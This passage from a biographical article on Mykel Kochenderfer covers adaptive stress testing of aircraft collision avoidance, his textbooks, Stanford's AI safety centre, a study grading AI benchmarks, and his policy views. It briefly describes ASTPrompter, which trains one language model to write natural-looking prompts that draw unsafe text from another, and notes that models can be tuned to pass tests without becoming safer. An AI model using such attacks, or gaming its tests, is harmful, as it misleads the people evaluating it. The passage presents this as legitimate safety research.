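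$$R(s,x) = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without a failure} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

The adversary receives a fixed bonus, R_E, for causing a near midair collision. Otherwise, it loses d, the distance between the aircraft at their closest point, so closer approaches score higher. At each earlier step, it receives the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose, which penalizes unlikely disturbances.

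The reward uses logarithms because an MDP adds rewards, whereas the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its disturbances. Two disturbances with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 have a joint probability of 0.2, and the logarithms of their probabilities add up to −1.6. For probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, the joint probability is 0.02 and the logarithms add up to −3.9. If both sequences end in a collision, the adversary receives a higher total reward for the first.

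Lee and colleagues looked for good sequences using Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many sequences and spends more time on openings that have worked well, while occasionally trying neglected ones. The search normally has to return to earlier states, but it couldn't read or set the state of the compiled software. Instead, the adversary chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same encounter, so the search could return to any earlier moment by replaying them.

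In one experiment, they took 100 encounters between two aircraft from the Lincoln encounter model and simulated each one 2,000 times. Both aircraft had a development version of ACAS X, the sensors were perfect, and the pilots always followed the advisories, responding to the first after 5 seconds and to later ones after 3 seconds. The search found a near midair collision in 18 of the 100 encounters. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found none.

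In one of the 18, ACAS X advised a pilot to climb. Before the pilot responded, the two aircraft crossed in altitude, so the pilot started climbing from below the other aircraft. ACAS X reversed its advice, but the pilot's delay made the reversal too late, and the near midair collision occurred 36 seconds into the encounter.

The 18% does not estimate how often ACAS X fails, because the encounters were already likely to become dangerous and an adversary chose what the pilots did. Each failure shows only that the simulated system can fail in that way, and engineers still have to judge whether real pilots would fly like that. Lee and colleagues considered several of the cases extremely unlikely. The other 82 encounters are harder to interpret, because the search may have missed a collision or there may have been none to find. A proof rules out every violation of the property it covers, but usually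 for a simpler model than the simulator.

A test with three aircraft was more directly useful. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages and the same instruction, so they kept approaching one another without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it for both ACAS X and TCAS.

Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. Out of 27,000 sequences for each case, they found 28 in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only TCAS failed. In some of the 28, ACAS X alerted later than TCAS, which left too little time because an aircraft was climbing or turning fast.

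Adaptive stress testing needs only a simulator, so it is fairly easy to apply to other systems. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied it to simulated cars and replaced tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose the disturbances. The new method found failures that were more likely to occur, and it used less computation. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), supported by GE, tested the software that predicts an aircraft's route. In one failure, a predicted turn continued about 3 nautical miles past the point where it should have ended. By 2025 Kochenderfer's group was also testing automated driving with diffusion models, the kind of AI that generates images. The size of the system matters much less than it does for Reluplex, but the search depends on a realistic simulator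 and cannot show that no failures remain.

### Four textbooks

Kochenderfer teaches courses on optimization, decision making under uncertainty and the validation of autonomous systems. His four textbooks, all published by MIT Press, cover the same subjects.

*Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2015) covers the theory of MDPs and POMDPs and then its applications. One chapter is about optimizing airborne collision avoidance.

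In *Algorithms for Optimization*, Kochenderfer and Wheeler (2019) teach ways to find the best design when there are too many to try them all. The book starts with derivatives and methods that move downhill step by step, then covers random and population-based searches, constraints, competing objectives, and quick approximations for designs that take a lot of time or money to test. It also covers expression optimization, the search for a good formula or program, which Kochenderfer had tried in 2003 with his block-stacking rules. The book is written for advanced undergraduates, graduate students and working engineers, and an appendix introduces Julia, a programming language for scientific computing. Tim Wheeler also helped the team that adapted adaptive stress testing to cars.

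Kyle Wray joined Kochenderfer and Wheeler as a coauthor of *Algorithms for Decision Making* (2022), which presents much of the 2015 book's material as algorithms. The problems it covers range from MDPs with known probabilities to ones where the decision maker has to learn the model, sees only part of the state or must deal with other decision makers.

*Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Sydney Katz, Anthony Corso and Robert Moss, covers how to check such a system once it exists. It explains how to specify what the system should do, search for failures and estimate how probable they are. It also covers reachability analysis, which works out every state a system could get into, and methods for explaining a system's behavior and monitoring it in use. The book puts sampling methods like adaptive stress testing and formal methods like Reluplex, which came from different traditions, into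 one framework. Booksellers gave its release date as 10 November 2026, but a free PDF was available well before then. A talk at JuliaCon 2025, a conference for users of Julia, applied methods from the book to aircraft collision avoidance.

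## AI safety work, public views and present posts

Kochenderfer co-directs the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which is separate from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. The Stanford center began as a much smaller group. An early prospectus, which gives no founding date, lists four professors: Kochenderfer, Clark Barrett, David Dill and Dorsa Sadigh, who works on machines that interact safely with people. The first three had developed Reluplex together, and that work won the 2024 CAV Award, a prize in computer-aided verification. The four planned to work on mathematical proof, safe learning and control, and ways to make AI fairer and easier to explain, but their plans did not include language models.

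The Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Industry Partnership & Membership Program* (2026) now lists five research areas: the safety of large language models and other generative AI, autonomous systems, verification and validation, human oversight, and governance. Barrett, Kochenderfer and Grace Gao, who works on navigation, are the co-directors, and Kiana Jafari is the executive director. The 16 affiliated faculty members include Dill, Sadigh, the psychiatrist Nina Vasan, and Steve Luby, a professor of medicine. More than 30 graduate students take part.

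Companies pay $50,000–300,000 a year to join the center, and those in the top tier help define research projects. That could be awkward because the center studies the safety of commercial products, but it publicly shares the results of member-funded research and releases its software as open source. The members in February 2026 were Torc Robotics, Accenture and NRI, none of which is a leading developer of language models. Past and present sponsors include DARPA, the National Science Foundation, Ford, IBM and Open Philanthropy.

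### Grading the tests of AI

In *The Evolution of Safety*, a 2025 interview with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Kochenderfer explained his interest in language models. The models contain a great deal of common-sense knowledge, which a household robot or a pilot's assistant would need. But they can make things up or give people harmful information, so he had made validating them a major focus of his research.

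In collision avoidance, engineers could compare two systems by counting near midair collisions. AI developers usually compare models with benchmarks, which are sets of test problems with a scoring method. Tech Brew (2025) reported that Anka Reuel, a doctoral student at Stanford, grew frustrated with several benchmarks while trying to use them in her research. She compared the field to "the Wild West" and led a study of benchmarks.

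*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), with Kochenderfer as senior author, graded 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria. The team drew the criteria from published work and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, researchers and users of AI. They kept only criteria that the interviewees agreed on and that a benchmark's developers could control.

For each criterion, a benchmark received 15 points if it fully met the criterion, 10 if it partly did, 5 if its developers mentioned the issue without dealing with it, and 0 otherwise. At least two authors graded each benchmark separately and then agreed on a score. They considered an average of 10 reasonably good.

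| Stage | Example of a criterion | Average score out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The developers define the ability they are testing | 10.8 |
| Implementation | A script reproduces the published results | 6.2 |
| Documentation | The developers report statistical uncertainty | 10.1 |
| Maintenance | Users have a way to report problems | 9.6 |

Implementation was the weakest stage. Only 3 of the 24 benchmarks came with an easy way to reproduce all the original results. For 14 of the 24, the developers had neither run the same model more than once nor reported any statistical uncertainty. This matters because a language model can give different answers to the same question. If one model scores 78, 81 and 84 on three runs of a test, another model that scores 83 on its only run may not be better.

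MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, had the lowest overall score, 5.5. GPQA, a test of hard science questions, scored 11.0. Anthropic, for example, had reported results on both when it introduced Claude 3, without mentioning the difference in quality. The UK government's AI Safety Institute included both in Inspect, its software for testing models. Reuel and colleagues worried that regulators would unknowingly rely on weak tests.

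Many of the faults, such as a missing contact address or unexplained code, take little time to fix. The team published a checklist for developers and a website where developers could challenge their scores. But all 46 criteria have equal weight, so a contact address counts as much as a clear definition of the ability under test. A developer could therefore raise a benchmark's score without making it a much better test.

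A more serious limitation is that the scores do not show whether a benchmark measures what it is supposed to. Reuel and colleagues left that question to specialists in each subject. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) found that people often use GPQA, which scored well, to support inflated claims about AI's ability to reason. A model can answer GPQA's science questions correctly without reasoning well about other things. In September 2026 Stanford HAI reported new Stanford research that found the same problem in many benchmarks.

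Kochenderfer has since worked on related questions with Reuel, Jafari and others. *More than Marketing?* (2025) is about how informative benchmarks are for people choosing an AI system. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (2025) extends the criticism to tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

### Stress-testing language models

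Kochenderfer and his colleagues developed adaptive stress testing for ACAS X. The method searches for the most likely way to make a particular system fail, whereas a benchmark uses the same fixed questions for every model. According to Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropic organization that funds the project, he now leads an effort to build an automated test of language models on the same principle and to sort the failures into types.

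It was probably among the first 27 projects in a program that Schmidt Sciences described in *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025). According to Carnegie Mellon University, the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco provides computing power for the program, and OpenAI provides access to its models.

Kochenderfer's laboratory had tried the idea before the program began. In *ASTPrompter*, Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained one language model to write prompts that make another produce unsafe text. Earlier methods aimed to succeed as often as possible and often produced strings of words that nobody would type. Such prompts are easy to filter out and reveal little about ordinary use. Hardy and colleagues therefore also rewarded the attacking model for writing likely text.

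They measured this with perplexity, which is low when a language model finds a text predictable. For a text of n words, or pieces of words, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to each word given the words before it. A two-word prompt has a perplexity of about 2.2 if its words have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and about 7.1 if they have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2. The ACAS X tests used the same sum of logarithms to penalize unlikely pilot behavior.

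A single setting controls the balance between likely prompts and successful ones. The attacks also worked on models from other families, including Mistral and Qwen.

The main difference from aviation is how failure is defined. A simulator can measure whether two aircraft had a near midair collision, but deciding whether a reply is unsafe takes judgment, and an automated search requires that judgment thousands of times. If the automatic judge is wrong, the search may find the judge's mistakes instead of the language model's.

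### From drones to international security

In 2015, Kochenderfer was already advising lawmakers on drones, a fast-growing technology. *Ensuring Aviation Safety in the Era of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2015) records a hearing of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure on 7 October that year. Pilots had reported more than 600 drone sightings so far in 2015, up from 238 in all of 2014, and Americans were expected to buy about 700,000 drones during the year.

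He told the subcommittee that risk depends on both the likelihood of an accident and its severity. Most consumer drones weighed less than a third as much as a Canada goose, the species that brought down a US Airways flight in 2009. He thought a drone would probably do less damage to an engine than a goose would, but he knew of no tests. Nine months of radar data showed no aircraft in many parts of the country, while the likelihood of a collision was orders of magnitude higher elsewhere.

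Kochenderfer recommended an altitude limit for drones that could fly above 400 feet. The limit would cost little because most of these drones already had an altimeter, and it would stop new owners from testing how high their drones could go. Geofencing, which keeps drones out of particular areas, was harder because it needs accurate positions and an up-to-date map. He thought it was too early to require a particular way for firefighters and other legitimate users to override these limits. When Representative Don Young suggested making drones shut down near airports, Kochenderfer pointed out that they would fall and might hurt someone.

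Tim Canoll, the president of the Air Line Pilots Association, was more worried, saying drone batteries were dense enough to "wreak havoc" on an aircraft. He also rejected the 500-foot and 100-foot definition of a near miss, because a pilot would need more room than that to avoid a collision. Kochenderfer had acknowledged there was "nothing magical" about the definition. He had found it useful for comparing collision avoidance systems in simulation, but Canoll wanted a measure pilots could use to decide when to act.

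By May 2025 Kochenderfer's main concern was AI. He told Stanford HAI that researchers had concentrated on building AI systems and paid relatively little attention to testing them rigorously before use. He feared that people would come to depend on the systems before anyone properly understood them, and this fear had inspired *Algorithms for Validation*. He wanted companies to do more than pass a government certification process. He argued that doing so was in their own interest because a major accident can be catastrophic for a company, as some developers of automated cars had found.

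He has also taken this message to policymakers in Washington and given opening remarks at the Congressional AI Boot Camp (Stanford University, *Advancing responsible AI in high-stakes environments*, 2025).

In November 2026 he told Stanford FSI that AI could do things he would not have imagined five years earlier. He again warned of "premature reliance on these technologies before they have been adequately validated," but he now put more emphasis on relations between countries. He asked how governments should coordinate when an AI-related security incident occurs, and he named biosecurity and cybersecurity as areas where rapid progress was creating problems. He said aviation and nuclear technology offered lessons in international cooperation, shared standards and the exchange of safety information.

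### The aviation comparison

The best argument for comparing AI with aviation is that aviation became safe without a complete theory of safety. The first commercial airliners came only a few decades after the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903. Kochenderfer attributes the progress since then to small improvements, repeated testing and some willingness to take risks. He told Stanford HAI that engineers should start with something basic rather than make the Golden Gate their first bridge.

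He sees the same approach in automated driving. Waymo tested its cars in realistic simulations, then on the road in a few places, such as San Francisco. It used what it learned there to improve the simulations and gradually expanded to other areas. ACAS X followed a similar path from radar data to simulation, flight tests and an agreed standard. Kochenderfer, with Wes Olson, James Kuchar and others, returned to that history in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), which is about winning regulators' acceptance.

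General-purpose AI is harder to test in this way. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* explains that current tests often fail when conditions change, when an interaction is long, or when a model can use tools such as a web browser. Developers can also train a model to do well on a test without making it safer.

ACAS X has one purpose and a short list of possible advisories, and its designers knew the conditions in which it would operate. By contrast, people use the same language model to write software, ask for medical advice and draft letters, and some try to make it misbehave. AI also advances faster. The FAA approved the ACAS Xa standard ten years after the 2010 proposal, whereas AI systems have mastered some benchmarks within months of their release, as Reuel and colleagues noted. A safety process that takes a decade would be assessing models that are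 no longer in use.

Tuning a system to its tests also happens outside AI. The ACAS X team tuned their system on its test encounters, but they could check it against independent flight tests and a physical definition of failure.

Kochenderfer told Stanford HAI that preventing a chatbot from explaining how to make a bomb is a very different problem from preventing a collision. He also said that no number of simulations can guarantee that a system is safe, and that an unrealistic simulation can badly mislead engineers. His answer is to use the most realistic model available and then start with a limited deployment.

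It is less clear what a limited deployment of a language model would be. Waymo could choose one city to operate in. An AI company can restrict who uses a model or which tools it can control, but even a small group of users can ask about almost anything. Restrictions would help most with actions, such as making payments or running software, because a company can list those and allow them one at a time.

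AI also lacks an equivalent of the encounter model, which described real traffic for the ACAS X team. AI companies have records of how people use their products but share little of this information, and Reuel and colleagues found that this makes it difficult for outsiders to build realistic tests. Aviation's practice of sharing safety data may therefore be more useful to AI than its testing methods. Kochenderfer does not propose copying aviation wholesale, and he told Stanford FSI that he also wanted to understand "what needs to be done differently."

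### Present posts

As of December 2026, Kochenderfer holds these posts, according to Stanford FSI, Stanford HAI and the Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Our People*:

- associate professor of aeronautics and astronautics at Stanford and, by courtesy, of computer science
- director of the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory
- senior fellow at HAI, an appointment that was new in May 2025
- co-director of the Stanford Center for AI Safety
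- editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*

He is also an associate editor of the *Journal of Aerospace Information Systems*.

Kochenderfer will become a co-director of Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) on 1 January 2027. CISAC is part of the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies and has one co-director from the natural sciences and one from the social sciences. Kochenderfer will fill the natural sciences position, and James Fearon, an expert on conflict within and between states, holds the other.

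Kochenderfer has admired the center since he took Scott Sagan's course on international security as an undergraduate. He told Stanford FSI that he is particularly interested in how countries could agree on developing and using AI responsibly. He also asked how to protect critical infrastructure and how AI is changing the way people get information. He thinks engineers cannot answer these questions without social scientists.
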